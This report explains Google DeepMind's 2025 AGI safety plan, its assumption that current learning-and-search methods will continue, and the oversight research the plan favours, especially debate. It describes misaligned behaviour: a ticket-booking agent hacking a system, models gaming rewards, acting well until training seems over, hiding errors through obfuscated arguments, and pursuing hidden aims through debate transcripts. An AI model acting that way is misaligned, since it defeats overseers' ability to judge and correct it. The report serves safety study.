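# Google DeepMind's assumption that AGI will come from current machine-learning methods

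## The plan and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, is one of several organisations trying to build it, and in April 2025 the company published a plan for preventing AGI from causing severe harm. The plan depends on the *current paradigm continuation assumption*, which is that for the foreseeable future developers will keep making the most capable AI systems in broadly the same way as now, by putting more and more computing power and data into systems that learn. Partly because of this assumption, the company puts safety research that fits today's systems ahead of slower, more theoretical work that might hold for any kind of intelligent machine. If AGI arrives by some other route, much of the favoured research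 may not apply to it.

### How developers make a deep-learning system

Today's leading AI systems are products of deep learning, which means training large neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, inside it. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers, passes through many layers of simple arithmetic, and comes out as another list, for instance a probability for every word that might come next in a sentence. No programmer picks the weights. Developers begin with random values, run the network on an example, and measure how far the output falls from the one they wanted. That measure is the loss. They then calculate, for every weight, in which direction a tiny change would raise the loss, and move the weight a little the other way:

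$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a network becomes capable through a very large number of these steps.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, does most of its learning in a stage called pretraining. Developers train the network on a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code to predict each fragment of text from the ones before it. Good predictions require a grasp of grammar, facts and, to some degree, reasoning, so the network acquires these along the way. The result is a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks.

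Much of the adapting uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and a human rater, another model or an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, gives each answer a score, or reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. In pretraining a model learns to imitate what people have already written, but reinforcement learning can lead it to any behaviour that earns a high score, including behaviour that nobody demonstrated or had in mind.

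Developers can also devote computing power to a model after training, while it is in use. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, explored many possible continuations of the game before each move. A language model can write several answers to a question and keep the best, or work through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 independent experts, calls giving models more computing power for intermediate steps "inference-time scaling" and credits it with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. According to the report, earlier improvements came largely from training bigger models on more data, but improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from inference-time scaling and from training after the pretraining stage.

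### Alignment and misalignment

Developers choose the data, the loss and the reward, but training produces the behaviour, and developers cannot simply read from the weights what a system will do in a situation that training never covered. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend for it, and a system that pursues some other goal is misaligned. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the company's announcement of the plan, gives the example of an AI system asked to book cinema tickets, which might hack into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. The system would have fulfilled the literal request in a way that the person making it would never have wanted.

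The plan identifies two sources of misalignment. In *specification gaming*, the reward or the training data is flawed. For example, a programming system rewarded for how many of its code changes go into use may learn to get changes past reviewers rather than to write good code. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the training data is consistent with more than one goal, and the system learns an unintended one. Nobody notices until a new situation arises in which the goals lead to different behaviour.

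*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the full statement of the plan, also defines misalignment more narrowly, as an AI system *knowingly* causing harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" is very broad here and covers any harm caused by a factor the system could in principle predict, even if the system could not put that factor into words and researchers would have to find it in the network's internal activity. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nothing in the conversation revealed the funeral, the harm does not count as misalignment, because its cause lies outside the system. Misalignment does include a model changing its verdict on an argument to suit the user's stated opinion, even though people would not call that plotting.

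### What the plan covers

The 145-page paper has thirty authors, including first author Rohin Shah and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. They present it as a roadmap with many open problems.

The plan aims to prevent *severe harm*, which Shah and colleagues define as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The permanent destruction of humanity would qualify, but a self-driving car crash would not, since fatal crashes already happen regularly. They say society should decide where the threshold lies between these two examples. The plan focuses on severe harm because engineers can't handle it as they handle problems with most technologies, by releasing a product in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. They can't wait to observe a catastrophe before deciding how to prevent one, so the work has to start while the evidence is still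 limited.

Shah and colleagues sort the dangers into four areas according to what drives them, because different causes call for different remedies:

- **Misuse.** A person deliberately uses the system to do harm, as when a hacker gets its help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment.** The system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent, for instance by giving a wrong answer that it can defend well enough to get past human checkers.
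- **Mistakes.** The system does harm without any sign of it in what it knows. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks.** Harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no change to any one of them would have prevented it.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out AI mistakes because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to keep them from becoming catastrophes, much as it already does with human mistakes. It leaves out structural risks because, in their view, these often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer can hardly create. To prevent misuse, the plan is to test models for dangerous capabilities and keep malicious users from getting access to any that are found.

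The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model to have the intended goals, which requires a reliable way to judge its outputs and a wide enough range of training cases. The second assumes that the first has failed. Engineers limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as a company's security staff would with an employee they do not trust, so that even a misaligned model cannot do severe damage.

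The plan is for AI at a level that Shah and colleagues call *Exceptional AGI*, meaning a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This is much more demanding than the description in the company's announcement, where AGI need only be as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The level comes from a scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the steps as "Emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person), "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Virtuoso" (the 99th, which Shah and colleagues renamed "Exceptional") and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). The general-purpose systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging" on that scale.

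The scale specifies how well a system must perform but is vague about the range of tasks it must handle. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that Morris and colleagues treat systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality. The vagueness matters little for the plan, because Shah and colleagues use the level as an illustration and do not claim that each danger begins there.

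The plan covers foreseeable capabilities that foundation models could gain through gradient descent. It leaves for later any novel risks from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and the possibility that a system's goals will drift as it revises its ideas after training.

### The five assumptions

Any plan for a technology that does not yet exist needs some picture of how it will come about. Shah and colleagues state theirs as five assumptions:

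1. **Current paradigm continuation.** Developers will keep building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future.
2. **No human ceiling.** AI capabilities will not stop advancing when they reach the level of the most capable people.
3. **Uncertain timelines.** Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, and it may be soon.
4. **Potential for acceleration.** AI that automates research could speed up the development of better AI, which would speed up research again.
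5. **Approximate continuity.** Capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, without large sudden jumps, though the growth may be very fast by the calendar.

This report is about the first of these assumptions. It is easy to overlook because the paper's extended summary numbers only the other four and mentions the current paradigm only as a qualification to the statement that there is no human ceiling. Yet some of the others depend on it. The case for smooth progress is based largely on the record of existing methods, and Shah and colleagues concede that a large enough change of paradigm could undermine it.

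### Why the plan has to be ready at any time

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They do not predict it, though the headline of a *Fortune* news story says the paper does (Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*). The paper collects forecasts that range over decades. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power needed for AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. She gave 2052 as her median date, then moved it to 2040 two years later. Surveys of AI researchers asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date with a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. These forecasts concern different milestones, so they do not give a single estimate, and Shah and colleagues conclude from them only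 that a wide range of dates is credible, including early ones.

Google DeepMind therefore favors what it calls an *anytime* approach, with measures that a developer could put in place quickly whenever the need arose. The case for this approach does not depend on believing that AGI will come by 2030. A company that may have only a few years needs safeguards it can add to the systems it already trains, because a better method might not be ready in time, whereas a company sure of having thirty years could fund basic theory first and design its safeguards afterwards. The need is more pressing because automated research could accelerate progress, leaving very little time between the first sign of a problem and the point at which it becomes dangerous.

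Shah and colleagues grant that some approaches to safety might offer stronger and more general theoretical guarantees than the rough, empirical methods they prefer, but they doubt that those approaches will be ready in time. Uncertain timelines alone would not be enough to choose the methods. To prepare measures for use at short notice, a developer also has to know roughly what sort of system they will be for, and the current paradigm assumption provides that knowledge.

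### Agent foundations and Kuhn's paradigms

One of the fields that Shah and colleagues leave out of the plan is agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of goals, beliefs and decisions in agents, however they are built. A typical question, which Peter de Blanc posed in 2011, is what an agent should pursue if its goal refers to things in its picture of the world and it then learns a better picture in which those things do not appear. A good answer would apply to a machine of any design, not only to neural networks. Shah and colleagues call the field a worthwhile long-term investment but do not think it is mature enough to rely on yet.

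Shah and colleagues take the word *paradigm* in their first assumption from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, whom they cite. In its central sense in Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a paradigm is an achievement so convincing that a whole field models its work on it. Physicists after Newton took from his mechanics their problems, their tools and their idea of a good solution. Most research in such a period, which Kuhn called normal science, solves puzzles within the paradigm without questioning it. Occasionally, failures accumulate, some researchers turn to a rival, and the field follows, as astronomers did when they moved from Ptolemy's earth-centred system to that of Copernicus. This is a paradigm shift. Kuhn was writing about theories of nature, but Shah and colleagues apply the idea to a way of building machines. A rival method would replace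 the current one by producing more capable systems, whether or not it explained anything better.

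## What Google DeepMind assumes, and how much the assumption covers

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain "the dominant approach to increasing AI capability" for the foreseeable future. Rival methods can exist, and can even do well in some uses, as long as the most capable systems keep coming from the current paradigm. How much this commits them to depends on what they count as the current paradigm, which they define as a set of technical approaches built on three ideas:

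1. Developers make AI more capable by scaling up computation and data, with the help of better hardware and software.
2. Learning and search are the main ways to turn that computation and data into capabilities.
3. New algorithms matter because they get more learning and search out of the same computation and data.

In learning, a system picks up an ability from data or experience rather than from rules written by programmers. Search generates many candidates, such as moves in a game or answers to a question, and keeps the best by some measure. AlphaGo combined the two by using networks that had learned which moves looked promising to decide which continuations to explore. Shah and colleagues give AlphaGo and LLMs as their main examples of the paradigm. They also include in the paradigm what developers build around a model, such as the tools it can call on and the "scaffolding", ordinary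 software that keeps a model working through a multi-step task.

The three ideas do not include neural networks or gradient descent, and Shah and colleagues mention deep learning only as the technique behind their examples. The omission makes sense because they take much of their thinking from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a particular problem. His cases included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in these fields used quite different techniques over the decades, but the winning ones all relied on large-scale learning and search. A definition based on that pattern is bound to be broad, because the pattern has held across several generations of methods.

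Shah and colleagues give two reasons for adopting the assumption. They think the current paradigm is the most likely route to highly capable AI in the foreseeable future, so a developer should have safeguards ready for it. They also argue that nobody can design effective safeguards without at least a basic model of how developers will build the AI. The first reason is a forecast, so evidence could count against it. The second holds however uncertain the forecast is, but it shows only that a planner needs some model of future AI, without favouring this one over any other.

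Someone can therefore accept the assumption for planning without being very confident that it is true. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) more or less does this in *On Google's Safety Plan*. He calls the defence of the assumption "strong and convincing" and says its authors should be more uncertain, but he accepts the assumption in the context of the plan.

### What would make it false

Shah and colleagues name two developments that would falsify the assumption. The current paradigm could "hit a wall", with progress slowing to a crawl indefinitely before AI is capable enough to pose the risks of severe harm that the plan is meant to prevent. Or a new paradigm could emerge and lead the field to abandon the current one. They respond to these possibilities with six claims about the period to about 2030.

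A stall in progress before AI reached dangerous capabilities would falsify the assumption, even though developers would presumably go on building AI as they do now if nothing better came along. Shah and colleagues assume that the paradigm will be the dominant approach to *increasing* capability, so they are also predicting that capability will increase. The plan needs that prediction to hold only until AI reaches dangerous capabilities. A later stall would not count against the assumption, because the safeguards would already be needed.

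The definition affects what would count as either development. If transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, stop improving and a new type of network trained in a new way restarts progress, then on a narrow definition the current paradigm has hit a wall and a rival has replaced it. On the definition that Shah and colleagues give, this could be an algorithmic innovation *within* the current paradigm, and the assumption would survive both objections. People who disagree about whether current methods will last may be making the same prediction but using different definitions.

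### The narrower scope of the plan

Shah and colleagues limit the plan itself to capabilities that foundation models could gain through gradient descent, which is much narrower than learning and search at scale. This is consistent with the wide definition, which is part of a forecast about how AI will develop, because the narrower scope is a decision about what to work on now. But a future system could fit the forecast and still fall outside the plan's focus.

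AlphaGo is one of the two main examples in the wide definition of the current paradigm. Its successors also fit that definition, but they are outside the narrower scope because they were not foundation models. Their networks learned by gradient descent, but entirely from games against themselves, and on a single game rather than on broad data. A much more general system might also be outside the scope if it learned from the start by trial and error in simulated worlds and never trained on human text. A system whose developers found its weights by some method other than gradient descent would be outside it too.

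Other changes would keep foundation models and gradient descent but still take a system beyond what the plan covers. For example, the plan leaves for later the risk that a system's goals will drift, which would require very powerful reasoning while the system is in use. Designers have given up much of current networks' ability to reason in long sequences of dependent steps so that training can run on many chips in parallel. Partly for this reason, Shah and colleagues defer goal drift, suggesting that reasoning powerful enough to cause it may not arise without significant architectural innovation. But their definition of the current paradigm includes algorithmic innovations such as a new architecture. The paradigm could therefore continue, as they define it, through a change that creates a danger they have no direct remedy for. They do say that many of their techniques could be extended to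 goal drift, and that developers should watch for the relevant ability.

Google DeepMind makes a similar choice about AI that improves AI. It expects automated researchers to do much the same kinds of work as human ones, such as writing code and running experiments, and it defers work on the risks of a system that edits its own weights.

The measures against misuse also depend on dangerous capabilities appearing in frontier models from a few central developers. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if the capabilities came from many components working together, each easy to reproduce. A developer could put safeguards on one component, but a malicious user could build a copy without them. Such a system could be made from the same kinds of models that exist today, connected differently.

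### A later definition from the same company

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence, uses "current paradigm" in a much more specific sense. In the paradigm it describes, developers pretrain a large transformer on human-generated data, adjust it in several further stages that include reinforcement learning, and then freeze its weights. When the model is in use, they improve its performance with extra computation, retrieved documents and tools. Three of the report's authors, Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, also worked on the 2025 plan.

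Genewein and colleagues say there is fairly broad agreement that this is not enough for AGI, even at the level of a median person. But they distinguish two ways in which it could change:

- "Evolutions" are additions that a large research community is already working on with frontier-scale models. Examples are a much longer working memory and continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after deployment.
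- "Paradigm shifts" are more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures. Possible examples are networks of spiking neurons that run on brain-inspired hardware, and pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of by prediction.

Much of what Genewein and colleagues call a paradigm shift would count as ordinary progress under Shah and colleagues' definition. For example, pretraining by reinforcement learning would still be learning, and it would still use a great deal of computation. The difference comes from how the two groups classify methods, not from a disagreement about the facts. Shah and colleagues classify methods by which inputs they use and how they use them, while Genewein and colleagues look largely at how far a method departs from current practice and whether many researchers are already pursuing it.

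Google DeepMind's line between evolution within the current paradigm and a paradigm shift is not perfectly sharp. The company mentions explicit models of the world as something that a shift might bring, but it also discusses robust world models as part of the paradigm's evolution. It counts Mamba, an existing alternative to the transformer that handles long texts with less computation, as part of that evolution too, but would count a "completely novel" architecture as a shift. The 2026 statement that the current paradigm is insufficient for AGI therefore does not refute the 2025 assumption that the current paradigm will continue. Both would be true if developers reached AGI by adding continual learning and better memory to today's models.

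### Albanie's test cases

The clearest account of the wide definition's limits comes from a podcast, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). Daniel Filan asked Albanie, who had worked mostly on the part of the paper about assumptions, how specific the assumption was, and they discussed five kinds of system. The last column below compares each with the plan's narrower focus on foundation models and gradient descent.

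| Kind of system | Albanie's answer | Within the narrower scope? |
|---|---|---|
| A successor to the transformer | Inside. A successor that continued the trend towards fewer built-in assumptions would "plausibly still fit", at least in his mind. | Yes, if developers train it on broad data by gradient descent |
| Evolutionary search | Inside "in some sense", because learning and search cover so much. He first asked Filan what alternatives to gradient descent he had in mind. | No |
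| A Bayesian expected-utility maximiser that improves with computation | No clear verdict. It would need "pretty heavy revisiting" of parts of the plan, though some Bayesian frameworks might fit. | It depends on how developers build it |
| Expert-system-like logic without learning | Outside, if it used neither search nor anything close to today's learning. He found it difficult to think of good examples. | No |
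| Brain uploads | Outside. He offered this example himself. | No |

Albanie explained his answer about the transformer by looking back at the convolutional networks that once dominated computer vision. A convolutional network examines an image through small windows, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A transformer has fewer such assumptions and has to learn more from data, which is a disadvantage when data is scarce. Shah and colleagues recount that transformers overtook convolutional networks in vision only when researchers pretrained them on far more than the million images in ImageNet, a standard dataset. Albanie sees the change as a natural continuation, a step towards more general use of computation, and he expects further steps in the same direction to count as the current paradigm. He did not discuss a successor that gained its advantage from more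 built-in structure.

Evolutionary search is the simplest example of learning without gradients. A developer makes many slightly different copies of a network, scores each on a task, discards the worst and makes new variants of the best, without calculating which way to move each weight. Filan tried to think of other replacements for gradient descent, but found this the only clear one. Switching to it would probably not change the plan much, because every candidate would still need a score, and people would still want that score to reflect good judgment.

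Whether logical systems would violate the assumption is less clear than the table suggests. Expert systems, which were prominent in the 1980s, apply rules that programmers obtain from human specialists. Shah and colleagues say that the dominance of systems with minimal use of learning would violate the assumption. In the interview, Albanie described a system that used neither learning nor search. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a rough example of a system that used a huge amount of search and hardly any learning. A modern counterpart for general reasoning would violate the assumption as the paper states it, but perhaps not as Albanie described it, because "learning and search" can mean that both are necessary or that either is enough. This ambiguity has little practical importance, since nobody seems close to building such a system.

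Brain uploading would mean copying a person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson has written about a society of such emulated people. An upload might need enormous computation, but its abilities would come from the original person, with machine learning playing no central part.

### The price of a loose assumption

Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research directions. Albanie agreed and called this one "quite a loose assumption", among the looser ones in the plan.

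The first half of the trade-off is a matter of probability. Every future in which gradient-trained foundation models stay dominant is also a future in which learning and search at scale stay dominant, but there are other futures of the second kind. If $N$ is the narrow forecast and $W$ the wide one, then

$$P(N) = P(W)\,P(N \mid W) \le P(W)$$

A safety measure that works for every system that $W$ allows will also work for every system that $N$ allows, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a technique might rely on frozen weights, or on a model that writes out its reasoning in English. These features are common now, but the definition of $W$ doesn't require them. The wide forecast therefore gives a developer reason to expect a measure to be useful only if it doesn't depend on such features.

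Someone could mistakenly use an argument for the wide forecast to justify a measure that depends on the narrow one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that learning and search stay dominant and, if they do, a 70% chance that the dominant systems are gradient-trained foundation models. A technique that works only on such models would then have a 63% chance of applying, and a developer who cited the 90% figure would overstate the case for it.

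Shah and colleagues are only partly open to this criticism. The claim they derive directly from the wide definition, that a system that learns needs a reliable signal about which of its actions are good, is fairly general. Their evidence also comes mainly from deep learning, including the growth of its training runs and the money and expertise behind it, so it supports the narrow forecast as well as the wide one. But they don't estimate the probability of either forecast, or say how much of their confidence would remain if a method without gradient descent became dominant but still fell within their definition of the paradigm.

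### When a system fits the definition but not the plan

The Bayesian agent is the most difficult of Albanie's cases. Such an agent has a set of hypotheses about how the world works and assigns a probability to each. When it gets new evidence $e$, it updates the probability of each hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

It then picks the plan of action $a$ with the highest expected utility, where the utility $U$ measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard:

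$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid e)\; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid h, a\,]$$

Filan asked about an agent of this kind that had limited computing power and got better with more. No such agent competes with today's frontier models, but there is a well-developed theory of how one would behave with unlimited computing power. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an idealised agent whose hypotheses cover every environment that a computer program could produce and every reward that one could define. Simpler hypotheses start with higher probabilities, which fall exponentially with the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. AIXI achieves the highest possible average reward over all these environments, weighted by their simplicity. No computer can run AIXI, but some programs approximate it and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. The crudest of these need very rapidly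 growing amounts of computation for steady gains, and even the better ones remain impractical.

A practical version would seem to satisfy all three founding ideas. It would improve with more computation and data. Updating on evidence is a kind of learning, and comparing plans is a kind of search. Better algorithms would let it do both with less computation. Filan therefore suggested that it would not break the assumption. Albanie did not deny this, but he worried that the plan depends heavily on core concepts from machine learning. He gave the example of amplified oversight, the use of AI systems to help people judge outputs that they could not judge well alone. Those judgments are meant to provide a good learning signal, which assumes something about how developers will train the model.

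An LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training, but AIXI learns throughout its existence. Genewein and colleagues say that it should be compared with a whole training procedure rather than a finished model. Developers of a similar agent could not use people's judgments to shape its behaviour, test the result and then release a system that had stopped learning. They would have to work out where in the agent those judgments should go.

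Filan's proposed answer was that the agent could be uncertain about its reward and treat people's judgments as evidence about what the reward really is. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley have developed this idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants while working with that person. Amplified oversight would then still be useful, since better judgments would be better evidence. Albanie accepted the point, and agreed that a Bayesian system would fit if "Bayesian" just meant handling uncertainty well.

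The proposal works only for an agent that is uncertain about its goal. If programmers wrote a complete utility function into the agent, human feedback could change its beliefs about people but not its goal. The wide definition does not distinguish between these two agents, since both would learn, search and improve with more computation.

A Bayesian agent might also develop from today's models. According to Genewein and colleagues, pretraining a large network to predict text can be seen as a rough approximation, within limited resources, of the ideal predictor inside AIXI. Under the theory, the next step would be to add explicit planning. They say it is an open question how close current agents come to this. An agent built this way would have a pretrained foundation model at its core, so much of the existing safety research could apply to it directly. An agent that followed the same equations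 without a neural network would need most of that research redone.

Albanie judged whether a system belonged to the paradigm by the inputs that make AI more capable, mainly computation and research effort. The safeguards depend on other features, such as whether people's judgments can shape the system's goals during a training stage, and whether those goals stay the same afterwards. A new design could change these features without changing the inputs. If computation, learning and search were still producing the best AI, developers would be right to say that the paradigm had continued, but they would still have to check whether their safeguards worked on the new design.

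## How the assumption selects the safety research

The current paradigm assumption shapes the plan mainly through the premise that learning and search will be key components of future AI systems. Both need a measure of what is good, and a system built with either will tend to exploit any flaw in that measure. Shah and colleagues conclude that developers need an accurate oversight signal, meaning a reliable judgment of whether a given action is good or bad.

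For simple tasks, a person can judge how well an AI system has done. But few people could tell how good one of AlphaGo's moves is, and the same difficulty will spread to other kinds of work as AI systems outdo the people who check them. DeepMind's plan therefore relies on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge. The need for amplification comes from a different assumption, that AI will not stop at the human level. If it did stop there, developers could rely much more on human raters.

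An accurate signal would still leave two problems. Developers can apply it only to what the system does during training, so the system may behave badly in situations that training never covered. Each judgment also takes a lot of resources, so checking everything a widely used system does is impractical. Robust training addresses the first problem by widening the range of training cases, especially by adding those that cause failures. Monitoring addresses the second by running light checks on everything and intensive checks on the few cases that look suspicious. Both work better with models that can estimate their own uncertainty, because developers can then concentrate training and intensive checks on the doubtful cases.

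This derivation assumes very little about how a future system will work beyond a training stage in which people's judgments shape its behaviour, but some of the techniques used to carry it out assume much more.

### Amplified oversight

Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard for amplified oversight. The feedback on an output should be as good as a human judge would give if they understood every reason the AI system had for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit. Meeting this standard would prevent specification gaming, in which a model earns a high reward for an answer that merely looks good.

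Many tasks don't need such elaborate help. If a program can check an answer, developers can use the result as the reward. If it can't, people can rate the model's answers, which is usually easier than writing good answers themselves. Once the answers are too long or subtle to rate, a second model can point out possible mistakes. McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that human raters caught more bugs in model-written code when a critique model helped them. But a rater may not be able to tell whether the critique is right either. The next step is a debate, in which the first model replies to the critique.

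### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two copies of a model argue before a human judge, who decides which of them is right. The winner's reward comes at the loser's expense, and both copies learn from many such contests. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the method with a large change to a computer program:

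1. One debater writes the new code.
2. The other claims that a certain function gives the wrong result on a certain input.
3. The first defends the function by tracing what it does, step by step.
4. The second picks one step and claims that a software library used there behaves differently.
5. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company has a different version installed.
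6. The judge looks up the version.

The judge has settled the dispute by checking one narrow fact, without reading the rest of the code. The debaters have followed a single path through an enormous tree of possible claims and objections. Each debater must still account for the whole tree, because the opponent could have steered towards a mistake on any branch.

The 2018 proposal included a proof about a judge with only polynomial time, which means that the judge's effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, this judge can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Some of these problems may need exponential time to solve directly.

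Real models have limited computing power, so an honest debater might lose because defending the truth takes more computation than it can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) solved this for a more limited class of problems. In its simplest setting, if solving a problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs roughly $T \log T$ steps and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as $T$ grows. The method requires that the debaters be able to write out their reasoning in full, in a form that people could check if they had enough time.

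Complexity theorists already knew how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful, untrusted prover. Their main theorems apply to problems with exact mathematical definitions, but not to computations that consult a black box such as human judgment. Debate avoids this limitation by having two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some efficient single-prover methods to computations that consult a black box, so debate may not be the only option.

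### Hiding a mistake in a debate

Writing out every argument in full takes a lot of work, so developers would prefer debaters to break a claim into parts and argue about only one of them. But this allows a dishonest debater to use an obfuscated argument, in which the debater splits a false claim so that at least one part must be wrong but neither side can find out which.

For example, suppose that a number $x$ is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime. A standard test quickly shows both sides that $x$ has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains none. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which to challenge. Obfuscated arguments appeared in early experiments with debate as well as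 in theory.

In response, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. The challenger, called the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and must say whether its probability is too high or too low, and is rewarded only if that answer is right. The process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to answer.

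Suppose there are ten subclaims and one is false, but nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, the next error will be about one percentage point. Rewards depend on the size of the error, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the mistake.

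The general theorem concerns the prover's expected payoff $V$ in a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims. An honest prover can secure, on almost every question,

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

while a good estimator can hold any prover's average payoff down to

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

Here $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is, and $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. If $\eta$ is small enough, a prover that is right 60% of the time can get at most about 60% of what honest play would get.

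The guarantee for the honest prover requires that the prover can answer every subclaim that comes up and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4. A chain of ten essential steps is more fragile, with a $\rho$ of 10.

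An honest prover with only fragile arguments will lose even when the answer is true. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff holds without either condition. Long arguments are also a practical problem. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, honest play secures a payoff of only 1/4096. The error $\eta$ has to be much smaller than that, and the estimator's computation grows with $1/\eta^2$.

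An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

### From the theorems to real models

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. For a circuit with $m$ logic gates, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 m + 3$ bits. With a million gates this is about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed gate and three give its output and two inputs. The result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

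These theorems treat a debater as a function that takes in messages and produces a reply, so the debater need not be a neural network. Google DeepMind's plan for using debate does rely on current methods, because it intends to train models by reward until they argue well. Under the prover-estimator theorem, the answers are correct if training reaches an equilibrium of the game, but there is no guarantee that training a large language model will reach one.

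The experiments that Shah and colleagues review give only modest support for debate. Many of them used a reading test in which the debaters could see a text and the judge could not. In early studies with human debaters, debate didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. It did in a later study, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. When Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the weaker judge model directly. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate and improved accuracy by about 4%. All this work dates from 2024 or earlier and used models far weaker than today's, so the results may no longer hold. Researchers also lack a good way to imitate the gap between a person and a superhuman system. Hiding a text from the judge reproduces a difference in knowledge but not in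 reasoning ability or persuasiveness.

Debate also depends on a model being able to put its reasons into words. A system might choose an action because of statistical patterns that have no short description, and Shah and colleagues leave open how a judge could take those into account. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how a model could answer honestly and still pursue a hidden aim, for instance by disclosing information through the transcript.

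### Robust training

Full debates would take too many resources to run on every training example, so developers also need a judge that uses fewer, usually another AI model that approximates the result of a full debate. This lets them test a system on far more cases, which matters because a system that behaves well on average can still do great damage in a rare situation. For example, it might behave well until it receives convincing evidence that training is over.

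To find and fix such failures in advance, developers generate unusual inputs, have the judge score the system's responses, and train the system to do better on them. They can have a language model write difficult inputs or search automatically for the ones that cause the worst behaviour, which is called adversarial training. In active learning, they choose the cases the model is least certain about, because it learns the most from them.

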